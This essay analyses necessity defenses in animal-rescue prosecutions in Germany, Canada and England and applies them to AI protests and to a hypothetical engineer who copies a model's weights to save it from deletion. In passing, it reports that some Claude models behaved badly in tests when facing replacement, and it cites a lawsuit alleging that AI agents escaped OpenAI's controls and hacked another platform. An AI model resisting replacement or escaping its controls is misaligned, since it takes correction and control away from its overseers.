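Section 34 of the German Criminal Code makes an otherwise criminal act lawful if the person did it to avert a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honor, property or "another legal interest." There must be no other way to avert the danger, the act must be an appropriate means of doing so, and the protected interest must substantially outweigh the one harmed. *Strafbarkeit sogenannter „Stalleinbrüche“* (2018), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), goes through the Naumburg court's reasoning and compares it with the views of other courts and scholars.

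The court held that animal welfare is "another legal interest" under section 34 because Article 20a of the German constitution protects it, and the Animal Welfare Act and a regulation on farm animals specify how. Most German legal scholars agree, but a minority would limit section 34 to interests that ultimately belong to individual people.

Section 34 also refers to averting the danger "from oneself or another," wording similar to that of the Hawaii statute under which Kenneth LeVasseur lost. *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle*, a set of German teaching notes, points out that the Naumburg court did not address this phrase. In the prevailing view, the phrase only clarifies that the endangered interest may be someone else's, so the activists didn't have to show that a pig is a person.

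**A present danger.** In California, Hsiung's claim of an emergency failed because of months of planning. The Naumburg judges treated the breaches as a continuing danger, one that stays present as long as the conditions last. Under this rule, activists can investigate and prepare without losing the defense. Christopher Berry of the Nonhuman Rights Project argued for something similar in California.

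The court said that people who discover violations must normally go to the authorities first, unless that would be hopeless from the start. The Magdeburg court had found that it was hopeless in this case because official inspectors had covered up the illegal conditions, the authorities could not bring them under control, and nobody pursued violations without clear evidence.

The lawyers Scheuerl and Glock objected in a law journal that official inaction does not entitle private people to investigate, and that German authorities have a legal duty to pursue offenses. The parliament's research service replies that section 34 depends on whether help was actually available, which a duty to help doesn't guarantee. This seems right. The Magdeburg findings also fit a wider pattern that the law professor Jens Bülte describes in *Zur faktischen Straflosigkeit institutionalisierter Agrarkriminalität*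 (2018). Bülte, who later submitted an amicus brief in Hsiung's California appeal, writes that German courts punish isolated acts of cruelty, such as a woman trampling 33 mice for a fetish video, while people who commit cruelty thousands of times on farms go unpunished and may even receive subsidies.

Four months passed between the filming and any official action, but the court held that an act against a continuing danger can be justified even if it averts the danger only later. This is probably the weakest part of the ruling. The research service doubts it, because section 34 exists for situations that require immediate action. Scheuerl and Glock add that the activists would have given the animals the best chance by immediately reporting what they had filmed. That is a fair criticism of what the activists did afterward, but a weaker objection to the entry itself, since they had to go in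 to get the footage.

The judges decided that the animals' considerable suffering outweighed the company's right to control who entered its buildings, partly because the company was responsible for the suffering. The owner's responsibility strengthens the case for stepping in under section 34, but not under Hawaii's statute.

The activists had received reliable tips about massive violations, and the court said that mere suspicion would not have been enough. The Magdeburg court thought that activists without reliable knowledge could still have relied on an honest mistake about the facts, which removes criminal intent under German law. The Naumburg court did not rule on that question.

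The Magdeburg court had also acquitted the activists under section 32, which covers defense of others, holding that an animal can be "another." The Naumburg court refused to apply section 32 because nothing showed that the activists had meant to protect the particular pigs then in the barns. Most scholars reject the idea that section 32 covers animals, according to the research service, but *Die Notwehr*, another set of teaching notes, lists several commentaries and textbooks that accept it.

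### How far the Naumburg ruling reaches

The research service stresses two unusual features of the case. The lower court had established that the authorities knew of the violations and refused to act, and that the activists had reliable information before they went in. The service concludes that the defense would fail if either were missing. Germans therefore have no general right to enter a barn because they suspect cruelty.

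Another German case that year ended in convictions. A farmer in southwestern Germany caught two activists in the first of the turkey barns they had targeted and handed them over to the police. A district court in Schwäbisch Hall convicted them of trespass, and the regional court in Heilbronn upheld the convictions. On September 4, 2018, the higher regional court in Stuttgart dismissed one activist's further appeal, according to the meat-industry report *Stalininbrüche punishable by animal rights activists*. Scheuerl, the critic of the Naumburg ruling, was the farmer's lawyer, so he was not a neutral commentator.

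In what seems to be the same case, the Heilbronn court had expressly left open whether section 34 can protect animal welfare at all. The conviction doesn't necessarily contradict the Naumburg ruling. Under German law, a higher regional court that wants to depart from another's ruling on such a question must refer it to the Federal Court of Justice. The Stuttgart court decided the appeal itself, so it presumably thought the facts differed from those in the Naumburg case.

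Politicians reacted by looking for tougher penalties. The research service wrote its paper for a member of parliament, partly to work out how a heavier punishment for barn break-ins could fit into the criminal code. A heavier punishment would not directly undo the Naumburg ruling, because an act that section 34 justifies is lawful and carries no punishment, but it might lead judges to give more weight to the farmer's interests.

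Climate activists have since tried to use the same section. In November 2022 the district court in Flensburg acquitted a man who had occupied a tree to stop people from felling it, holding that the risks of climate change are a present danger under section 34. The headnotes to AG Flensburg (2022) rely on Article 20a, as the Naumburg court did. A higher court overturned the acquittal the following year. AG München's *Strafbarkeit des unbefugten Überwindens einer Stadionbande durch Klima-Aktivisten während eines Fußballspiels* (2023) concerns activists who ran onto a football pitch during a match to press politicians to act. The Munich court held that such entry can be criminal trespass. The pig farm activists' actions were much more closely connected to the harm, since they entered the building where the violations were taking place and collected evidence of them.

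### The Excelsior occupation in Canada

In April 2019 Amy Soranno and Nick Schafer led about 50 protesters into Excelsior Hog Farm in Abbotsford, British Columbia. According to Hill, the protesters demanded that the farm let the media film the pigs, the farm agreed, and they left voluntarily two hours later. The Supreme Court of Canada's case summary in *Amy Elysia Soranno, et al. v. His Majesty the King* (2024) says they occupied a barn and a breeding room and disrupted the farm for about six hours in all.

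Prosecutors charged Soranno and Schafer with mischief and with breaking and entering to commit mischief. In Canada, mischief includes interfering with the lawful use or operation of property. The defense argued that if Excelsior was illegally mistreating its pigs, the protesters had not interfered with a lawful use. The trial judge stopped the defense from questioning one of the owners further about the pigs' care and refused to admit a video of mistreatment. A jury convicted both activists in July 2022.

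On appeal, the activists argued that the judge had been wrong to treat evidence of mistreatment as irrelevant. They also argued that the judge should have told jurors to ignore a veterinarian's opinion evidence, as CTV News' *B.C.'s highest court dismisses hog farm protesters' appeal* reports. The British Columbia Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on January 12, 2024. The court noted that earlier courts had often simply assumed the use of the property was lawful, probably because it was obvious, in a passage included in Revue de droit criminel's *L'utilisation légale d'un bien face à une accusation de méfait* (2025). The activists' argument was therefore fairly new, but better evidence might not have saved it. Even if workers had treated some pigs illegally, much of what a hog farm does on an ordinary day is legal, and an occupation interrupts all of it. The Supreme Court of Canada refused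 to hear the case that August.

The jury does not appear to have considered necessity, and neither ground of appeal depended on it. A Canadian judge lets a jury consider the defense only if the evidence gives it an "air of reality." *B.C. court’s rejection of necessity defence a blow to fighting climate change* (Olijnyk, 2020) quotes that phrase from a ruling against two pipeline protesters. The defendant needs evidence that the danger was imminent, that there was no reasonable legal alternative, and that the response was proportionate.

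The defense would probably have failed on the second requirement. In the pipeline case, the Court of Appeal counted public advocacy, lawful protest, civil litigation and the political process as legal alternatives, according to Climate Case Chart's *Trans Mountain Pipeline ULC v. Mivasair*. Those options are almost always open to people who want publicity, as Soranno and Schafer did. The Naumburg court considered only whether the authorities would act on the farm in question. In Canada, a rescuer who took a single dying pig from a farm could fairly argue that an election would not save it, but that was not what happened at Excelsior.

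The trial court sentenced both activists to 30 days in jail. In June 2024 the Court of Appeal replaced this with 120 days of house arrest and a year of probation. While under house arrest, they could not come within five kilometers of the farm, according to Animal Justice, a group that campaigns for animals. The group complains in *BC Court of Appeal Upholds Convictions in Excelsior Hog Farm Sit-In* that the farm had not faced a single charge despite several videos since 2019. Evidence of official inaction helped to acquit the activists in Germany, but the Excelsior jury never had to consider whether officials had failed.

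### The MBR Acres beagles in England

MBR Acres, near Huntingdon in Cambridgeshire, breeds beagles mostly for laboratories. On December 20, 2022, activists from Animal Rebellion, now called Animal Rising, cut through its fence or climbed over it on ladders. They took 20 puppies and escaped with 18. Some waited for the police, and others handed themselves in later. Prosecutors charged 18 people with burglary and divided them among four trials, mainly because they would not all fit in one courtroom.

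| Trial | Court | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cambridge | Five guilty | Three suspended prison terms of 18 months; one conditional discharge; one sentence postponed |
| January 2026 | Cambridge | Four not guilty | None |
| Early 2026 | Peterborough | Four guilty | Two suspended prison terms of nine months; two conditional discharges |
| March 2026 | Peterborough | Five not guilty | None |

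A conditional discharge means no punishment unless the person offends again. *Campaigners vow to keep fighting after beagle rescue sentencing* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that the man whose sentence was postponed was also facing trial over five beagles taken from MBR that June.

In the first trial, the judge ruled that necessity did not apply in law, according to Simple Heart's *Four Takeaways from the Shocking Conviction in the Beagle Rescue Trial*. The ruling was not surprising, because English courts generally limit such defenses to threats of death or serious injury to people. The defendants could still argue that they had not acted dishonestly. Burglary of this kind involves theft, and under the Theft Act 1968 a person steals only by taking property dishonestly.

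Samuel March, a barrister for two of the defendants in the fourth trial, describes the judge's direction to the jury in *Activists cleared of “burglary” after rescuing beagle puppies bred for laboratory testing* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026). Jurors first had to decide what each defendant genuinely believed, whether or not the belief was reasonable, and then whether ordinary decent people would consider taking the dogs dishonest, given those beliefs. The prosecution accepted that the beliefs were genuine, so only the second question was in dispute.

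In *R v Ghosh* (1982), the Court of Appeal gave Robin Hood and "ardent anti-vivisectionists who remove animals from vivisection laboratories" as examples of people who act dishonestly despite their moral beliefs. The remark wasn't binding, because the case was not about animals, and courts have since replaced the *Ghosh* test. March points out that two juries have disagreed with the court's view. Two other juries convicted, and may have agreed with it.

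At the fourth trial, Danielle Manson, another defense barrister, distinguished disobedience from dishonesty. This is reasonable, since the activists had planned in secret, with untraceable phones, but publicly admitted what they did. The prosecutor, Mitchell Cohen, asked jurors whether they would break the law themselves and rely on a jury to excuse them later. That is a good question about whether the action was wise or right, but a person could answer no and still think the activists were honest.

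One judge heard both Cambridge trials and another heard both Peterborough trials. Each judge had one trial end in conviction and one in acquittal, so neither the judge nor the location explains why the verdicts differed. Evidence about the dogs may have mattered more. Simple Heart's *They Faced 10 Years in Prison for Rescuing Beagles* quotes the judge's ruling before the first trial that "no defendant may give evidence of the conditions" at MBR. Real Media reports that defendants in the second trial could speak more freely about the facility. One of them told the jury about cages without bedding, and the jury acquitted in under 90 minutes, according to One Pump Court's *Sarah-Jane Ewart, Margo Munro Kerr and Meghan Curran’s clients acquitted of burglary* (2026).

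But in the fourth trial, the defendants could not describe what they had read in their sources, and the jury still acquitted them after more than nine hours. The jurors did learn from the agreed facts that a license covering MBR allowed dogs to be bled under an anesthetic from which they would not wake.

Hsiung attributes the acquittals to better storytelling. In Simple Heart's *My Wife Broke Into a Lab to Rescue Dogs* (2026), he writes that the acquitted defendants talked about helping others, while the convicted ones argued about animal testing. His wife, Rose Patterson, organized the action and was a defendant in the fourth trial. She introduced a statement about her honesty from the broadcaster Chris Packham, although this let the prosecution question her about three earlier convictions. The jurors asked to hear the statement again, which suggests that her character mattered to at least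 some of them.

The order of the verdicts slightly supports Hsiung's theory, because in each court the acquittal came second, after the defense had seen what failed. But with one conviction and one acquittal in each court, that order would occur by chance one time in four. The third jury also convicted, although the defense had seen in the January acquittal what could work.

### Text, conduct and juries

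The German judges could weigh the pigs' suffering because section 34 protects any legal interest, and the constitution makes animal welfare one. That wording would not have been enough for the MBR defendants, though. The breeder was licensed, and the judge in the first trial said that inspections had raised no concerns. The Naumburg activists won because the farm was breaking the rules, and the authorities knew but did not enforce them. German law gives much less help to someone who objects to treatment that the rules allow.

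The activists' conduct matters most when judges weigh one harm against another. Filming interferes with the owner's control of a building for a night. Taking an animal also interferes with property, so a German court would have more harm to the farmer to weigh. But removal would answer the two doubts about the Naumburg case, because it helps a particular animal immediately and shows an intention to protect it. The Excelsior occupation had neither the limited interference of filming nor the immediate benefit of removal, since it shut down much of a working farm for hours without getting any pig to a vet. Conduct also determines the charge, and because trespass alone is usually not a crime in England, activists who only filmed there, as the Germans did, might not have faced a criminal charge.

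The English results depended on having juries and on an offense that raised a moral question, whether the defendants had acted dishonestly. The Canadian jurors had no comparable question to answer, because mischief doesn't require dishonesty and the judge had excluded the evidence that might have made the farm's conduct relevant. Germany has no juries of this kind, and its prosecutors can appeal an acquittal, so a higher court was able to rule on necessity and give reasons that later defendants can cite. The MBR acquittals, like the one in Utah, set no precedent. Nine people went free and nine were convicted for their parts in the same operation, and the four verdicts don't establish which jurors applied the test correctly.

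Proposed reforms would take away the right to a jury in cases this serious, as March noted in March 2026. A judge sitting alone would then have to decide what ordinary decent people think about taking beagles from a breeder.

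## Campaigns to protect AI models and a necessity claim against an AI company

As of December 5, 2026, there appear to be no public reports of anyone taking an AI model and calling it a rescue. People have leaked models, however. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone anonymously posted the model's weights on the message board 4chan. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The leaker did not present the leak as a way to protect LLaMA.

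People who think AI models may need protection have so far relied on publicity and petitions, and in one case a lawyer. The closest thing to a courtroom test came from an attempt to protect people from the models. In 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had helped blockade OpenAI's headquarters because she believed its models could kill everyone.

### A lawyer for LaMDA

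Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's chatbot system LaMDA for hateful and discriminatory language when he came to believe it was sentient. He took his evidence to executives in April 2022, but they were not persuaded. That June he told his story to the Washington Post and published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA.

Lemoine told Wired that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his house to talk with it. He said the lawyer then started filing documents on LaMDA's behalf and that Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denied sending. Lemoine did not name the lawyer, and no court appears to have ruled on any such filing. Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

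Lemoine did much of what an open rescuer does before entering a farm. He complained to the people in charge, then published his evidence under his own name, but he did not try to copy the model.

His evidence was weak, though. Early in the published transcript, he suggested to LaMDA that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A system trained to continue conversations plausibly will tend to go along with such suggestions, so its request for a lawyer is little evidence that it wanted one.

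### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Users petitioned again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

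Many of these users were defending their own interests, such as a companion they had grown attached to or a tool they had built their work around. Some also worried about the model itself. Some campaigners asked OpenAI to publish the weights, which a rescuer would otherwise have to steal. But by then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves, so it was not clear that keeping the model available was kinder.

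The campaign's one success came from commercial pressure. OpenAI had a reason to restore the model because paying customers were angry, and it could do so within days because it still had the weights. An egg company has no customers who would be angry about losing a particular hen.

### Rights groups and stored weights

The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) focuses more directly on the models' own interests. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it with a ChatGPT persona called Maya. When the Guardian profiled the group in August 2025, its listed leaders included three humans and seven AIs. UFAIR wants to protect AI systems from deletion and forced obedience. It says some of them might be conscious, but doesn't claim that all are. It publishes and advocates publicly, so its work is closer to Patty Mark's early lawful campaigning than to her rescues.

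Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done some of what such groups want. In November 2025 it committed to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to models, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have interests, and safety, since some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in early 2026, it kept the model available to paying users.

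The commitment is voluntary, no outsider can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to run the stored models. But it separates retirement from deletion, and the law might come to treat the two differently. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) considers what US law should do if some future AI systems counted as persons. It concludes that permanent deletion might then be hard to justify, but that the law would almost always allow a reversible shutdown that stored a system's weights and state. On that view, breaking in to save a stored model would prevent a much smaller harm than breaking in to save one from deletion.

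Alexander and Simon replied to people who fear that AI rights would make a dangerous system harder to switch off. They name four, including Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Tegmark also spoke in support of Kaufmyn. His two positions are consistent, since both stem from concern about the danger AI might pose to people.

### The chained doors at OpenAI

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. She belongs to Stop AI, a small group. Its interim leader told KALW (2025) that the group wants "a permanent global ban" on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks.

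On February 22, 2025, members of the group put a chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors, locked it and sat down in front of the doors. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

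It was a Saturday, and the offices were closed. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes Guido Reichstadter, another member, speaking before he locked the doors: "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action." Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group, invited onlookers that day to join an "act of civil disobedience."

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors:

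- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse

Like open rescuers, the defendants admitted what they had done and wanted a trial for the publicity. They planned to argue necessity and wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about the dangers of AI. In November 2025, a member of their defense team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge quashed the subpoena the next month.

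Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Kirchner had missed a hearing in November, and the court had issued a warrant for his arrest. The group said he had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees. He then disappeared. These events were unrelated to Kaufmyn's charges, but they were bad for a campaign that depends on public trust in its nonviolence. Kaufmyn and about 20 supporters held a press conference on the morning of her first trial date. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's emailed press release.

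The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business interference charge on First Amendment grounds (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, reduced to seven by credits, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She entered jail on August 14, 2026.

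IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Kaufmyn as the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. That is right only if it means serving a sentence after conviction, because Reichstadter had spent time in the county jail the previous December for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of an appeal ruling in Kaufmyn's case, or of verdicts against the other two over the blockade.

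### What the jury may have heard about necessity

It is unclear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Before the trial, Kaufmyn guessed it would last about ten days if Begert allowed the defense and less if he didn't. The district attorney's announcement of the verdict doesn't mention the subject. But ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report whose title means "First in the World," says the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also testified as a defense expert. It is hard to see why a judge would admit his testimony in a trespass case if the danger of AI were irrelevant to the verdict.

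If Begert did give a necessity instruction, Kaufmyn got further than any open rescuer is known to have done. But Russell's evidence might instead have been admitted to show that Kaufmyn sincerely believed in necessity. Under the April 2026 ruling in Wayne Hsiung's case, such a belief can defeat a charge of trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Even then, the remarks at the doors would have given jurors mixed evidence, because people who announce civil disobedience generally expect to break the law, whereas a claim of necessity implies a belief that the act is lawful. Kaufmyn also said she was willing to accept the consequences.

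The defense would have been very difficult to prove under the ordinary California test, which requires an emergency. Kaufmyn told reporters that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. That is too far off to count as an emergency, and Hsiung lost on this point even though the hens in his case might have been days from death.

The protesters also had lawful alternatives, such as protesting on the sidewalk a few feet away. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said the group was turning to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies." That is a sensible plan, but saying so at trial would have helped the prosecution show that a lawful alternative existed. In November 2026 four nonprofits tried another lawful route, asking the same San Francisco court for an injunction against five AI developers, including OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education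 Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls that July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

That incident would help a future protester argue that their fear was reasonable. It couldn't help Kaufmyn, because it happened after the blockade. But the lawsuit that describes the incident would help prosecutors argue that a future protester could have sued instead.

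If judges only compared harms, a sincere fear of human extinction could excuse almost anything. For example, if blocking a door lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion (an invented figure), it would save eight lives on average in a population of eight billion. That would easily outweigh a misdemeanor, and many felonies too. Judges therefore have good reason to require that the danger be close and that the act do something to stop it.

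In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026), a political scientist at Lund University, sides with Kaufmyn on different grounds. He argues that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt a technology that is becoming harder to question. He adds that scholars of democracy have never seriously disputed the value of protest. That may be true of protest in general, but a court can accept it and still punish someone for chaining a door. His argument seems better suited to a plea for leniency, or to the free speech problem that led Begert to drop a charge.

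### Nuclear plants and pipelines

Opponents of nuclear power and nuclear weapons made similar arguments decades earlier, and mostly lost. The closest precedent is *State v. Warshow* (1980). In October 1977, protesters blocked the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, which was shut for repairs and refueling, to stop workers from restarting it. The Vermont Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to let them argue necessity. It considered radiation and nuclear waste long-term dangers, and a serious accident too speculative to count as imminent. An AI company's lawyer could make almost the same argument against a necessity claim.

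Protesters at military sites usually fared no better. In *United States v. Dorrell* (1985), a federal appeals court rejected the necessity defense of a man who had damaged property at a California base to protest the MX missile. The exceptions were mostly in trial courts. In *People v. Jarka* (1985), an Illinois judge instructed the jury on necessity in the trial of people who had protested at a naval training center against nuclear weapons and US policy in Central America, and the jury acquitted them.

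Climate activists later took up the defense, and some of the same people have moved on to AI. Reichstadter went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami in 2022, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). The climate cases have gone somewhat better for defendants than the nuclear ones:

- *Massachusetts, 2018.* Prosecutors reduced the charges against 13 people who had obstructed a gas pipeline in Boston to civil infractions. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll then found them not responsible by reason of necessity.
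- *Minnesota, 2018.* A judge agreed to let activists who had closed valves on oil pipelines argue necessity, and an appeals court let that ruling stand. He then acquitted them for lack of evidence before they could present the defense.
- *Washington State, 2021.* George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to block coal and oil trains. The state supreme court held that he could argue necessity because a legal alternative has to be a reasonable one, and years of failed attempts may show that none existed.

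These results give activists only limited support. The Boston defendants were no longer facing criminal charges, and the Minnesota jury did not decide the case. The Washington ruling is the most useful to activists because it came from a state's highest court and rejects the argument that people can always write to a legislator instead of breaking the law. But the judges in Hsiung's California appeal did not follow it.

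An English jury went further in 2008, when it acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had climbed a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal power station and painted on it. The activists relied on a statute that excuses damage done to protect other property, and the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. Russell was in a similar position at Kaufmyn's trial. An eminent witness can establish that a danger is real, but will find it much harder to show that painting a chimney or chaining a door reduces it.

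### Direct and indirect disobedience

The most influential American case on this point is *United States v. Schoon*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 1991. In December 1989, about thirty people went into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest US involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood and obstructed the office's work. Three of them appealed their convictions, arguing that they had acted to prevent bloodshed in El Salvador.

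The court divided civil disobedience into two kinds. Direct disobedience means breaking the law one objects to, or stopping that law from being carried out in a particular instance where it would cause a specific harm. The court gave the example of civil rights protesters who broke the segregation rules they opposed by sitting at lunch counters. It also gave the example of a city ordering a suspected carcinogen put into its drinking water, where protesters could prevent the contamination by blocking the delivery.

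Indirect disobedience means breaking a law one does not object to in order to influence a policy, as the Tucson protesters did when they obstructed a tax office. The court held that the necessity defense is never available in such cases, for three reasons. A lawful government policy does not count as a legal harm. The protest cannot prevent the harm by itself, because someone else has to change the policy. And people can always petition Congress instead.

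The second reason is the most convincing, because fake blood on a counter in Tucson could save someone in El Salvador only through a long chain of other people's decisions. The third reason is too broad, since petitioning Congress is possible even when it has no chance of working. The Washington court was right to ask whether an alternative is reasonable.

In a Minneapolis case, the defendants' act did prevent the harm. Three women parked their cars to shield a pro-Palestinian march from traffic in October 2024, and prosecutors charged them with petty misdemeanors. Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court* reports that Judge Bev Benson acquitted them on grounds of necessity, finding "a direct, causal connection" between the offense and the prevention of harm. The burden of proof may have helped too. In *Court Trial Order* (2025), which appears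 to come from the same case, the defense argued that the state had failed to overcome the necessity defense, whereas in California the defendant has to prove it. Although the women were taking part in a political protest, their defense did not depend on anyone changing a policy, because the parked cars themselves blocked traffic.

Kaufmyn's blockade was closer to the tax office protest than to the parked cars. In form it resembled blocking the delivery of a carcinogen, because the protesters obstructed the company they considered dangerous. But they locked an office that was already closed, and nothing suggests that this stopped any work on a model. Even a weekday blockade would have delayed some employees for an hour or two. To prevent the harm Kaufmyn feared, the protest had to persuade legislators, companies or the public, which makes it indirect under *Schoon*. That ruling doesn't bind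 California's state courts, and it concerned government policy rather than a private company, but its point about cause and effect applies equally here.

Open rescue is mostly direct because carrying out a dying hen and taking her to a vet prevents the harm to that hen, without anyone else having to change their mind. The reason isn't that rescuers object to the laws they break, since few of them want to abolish laws against trespass or theft. DxE's hot-car comparison, which The Intercept (2023) describes, depends on the same fact. Rescuing one hen helps her even if millions of others stay behind, just as freeing a dog from a hot car helps that dog even if there are dogs in other cars.

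The vigils, livestreams and lockdowns at Hsiung's mass actions were indirect, because they could help hens only by influencing people. Taking a healthy hen from a lawful cage is direct, but *Schoon* would still weigh against a necessity defense, because the court did not treat the effects of a lawful policy as a legal harm.

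## Whether the rescue of an AI model would meet the legal tests

Copying an AI model before its developer deletes it might be as direct a rescue as carrying a dying hen out of a farm. A hypothetical case is the easiest way to show how a California court would probably treat it.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco learns on March 1 that the company will delete the weights of a retired model on March 31. She thinks the model may be conscious. She asks her managers to store the weights, and they refuse. On March 30 she copies the weights and gives the copy to a small nonprofit, which promises to store it without running it. The next day she publishes a film in which she shows her face, gives her name, and explains what she did and why. The company deletes its own copy on schedule. State prosecutors charge her with stealing a trade secret and with copying computer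 data without permission, and her lawyer makes an offer of proof on necessity.

### Whether deletion is a significant evil

In *People v. Hsiung*, the appeals court looked to legislation to decide what counts as an evil, and it found a clear policy against cruelty to animals. California has no similar law against cruelty to AI. The precedents quoted in the opinion (published by the Animal Legal & Historical Center) also require "threatened physical harm," and an AI model has no body. The engineer's lawyer would have to rely on the standard jury instruction, which covers a significant "bodily harm or evil," and argue that an evil need not be bodily.

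Extending the cruelty statute to AI would not help the engineer much. The statute punishes needless suffering, neglect and malicious killing, but it doesn't forbid all killing. Egg farms, for example, lawfully kill hens whose laying has declined. Deleting stored weights causes no suffering at the time because the model isn't running, so it is closer to putting down a cat painlessly, which California allows, than to leaving a hen to die of thirst. She would have a better comparison if the company were making the model suffer while running it, but copying the weights wouldn't stop that.

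Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, but these laws have no force in California. The same laws also deny personhood to animals, yet all three states punish cruelty to animals. The engineer's main problem is therefore that no law protects AI models, not that some laws deny them personhood. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would be worse for someone in her position, because it would declare AI systems nonsentient and so settle against her, by statute, the fact she needs to prove. Unlike Kenneth LeVasseur in Hawaii, she does not have to get past a statutory definition of "another," because California judges developed the state's necessity defense.

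Her lawyer might argue that the weights are valuable property. The appeals court noted that in other states, preventing property damage can justify breaking the law, and training a large model can cost many millions of dollars. But here the owner is destroying its own property, which is generally legal and sometimes legally required. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had trained on users' photos. If the engineer's company were obeying a similar order, her defense would fail for much the same reason the California woman's did when she hoarded cats to save them from euthanasia.

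The evidence for consciousness is also much weaker for AI models than for hens. In the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, scientists and philosophers stated that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in birds. No comparable agreement exists about AI. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked the AI systems of the time against leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues then argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that conscious AI was a realistic possibility in the near future. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would rule out any program on an ordinary computer.

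Animal lawyers have made the rescue of an AI model harder to defend by stressing that animals are not machines. According to Roemer, Christopher Berry, in his brief for Hsiung, called René Descartes's view of animals as unthinking machines "uninformed and absurd." A judge who accepts that argument for hens may well think it counts against a machine.

If the engineer has to prove that deletion more likely than not harms someone, a realistic possibility of harm is not enough. She could reply that the risk itself is the evil. A driver who swerves across a solid line to avoid a shape that might be a child has surely done nothing wrong, even if the shape turns out to be a bag. This is a good argument about how to act under uncertainty, but the comparison is imperfect. The driver is unsure only whether the shape is a child, whose safety the law already values, while the engineer is unsure whether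 deletion harms anyone, and it is not yet settled whether such harm would matter in law.

### A deletion date and a month of preparation

Hsiung had the most trouble with imminence because he could not say which hens would be dying when he arrived. Imminence may be the engineer's strongest element, since she can name the model and the day. By March 30, the threat is specific and close, as the 1974 prison escape case *Lovercamp* required for an inmate fleeing an assault.

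The engineer also had no control over the date, which the company set, whereas Hsiung's farm actions coincided with an activist conference. If she spent the month asking managers to reconsider and copied the weights only after they finally refused, it looks as if she waited out of patience and not to plan the copying.

A prosecutor would answer that she had known about the deletion for a month, and the court described an emergency as an "unforeseen situation presenting a need for immediate medical attention." That phrase is better read as a description of Hsiung's facts than as a rule for every case. Read literally, it would defeat her defense because a model doesn't need medical attention. But it would also defeat the inmate in *Lovercamp*, who wanted to avoid an assault, not to get treatment, and the court cited that case with approval.

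Her preparations are harder to justify. She had a nonprofit ready to receive the weights, a legal opinion and a finished film, which suggests that she had decided well before March 30. The film is the least defensible because she could have made it afterward. She had a better reason to arrange safe custody, since copying the weights with nowhere secure to put them would have been reckless. The court also thought necessity suited "an extraordinary, or at least unusual, situation," whereas technology companies routinely delete old software.

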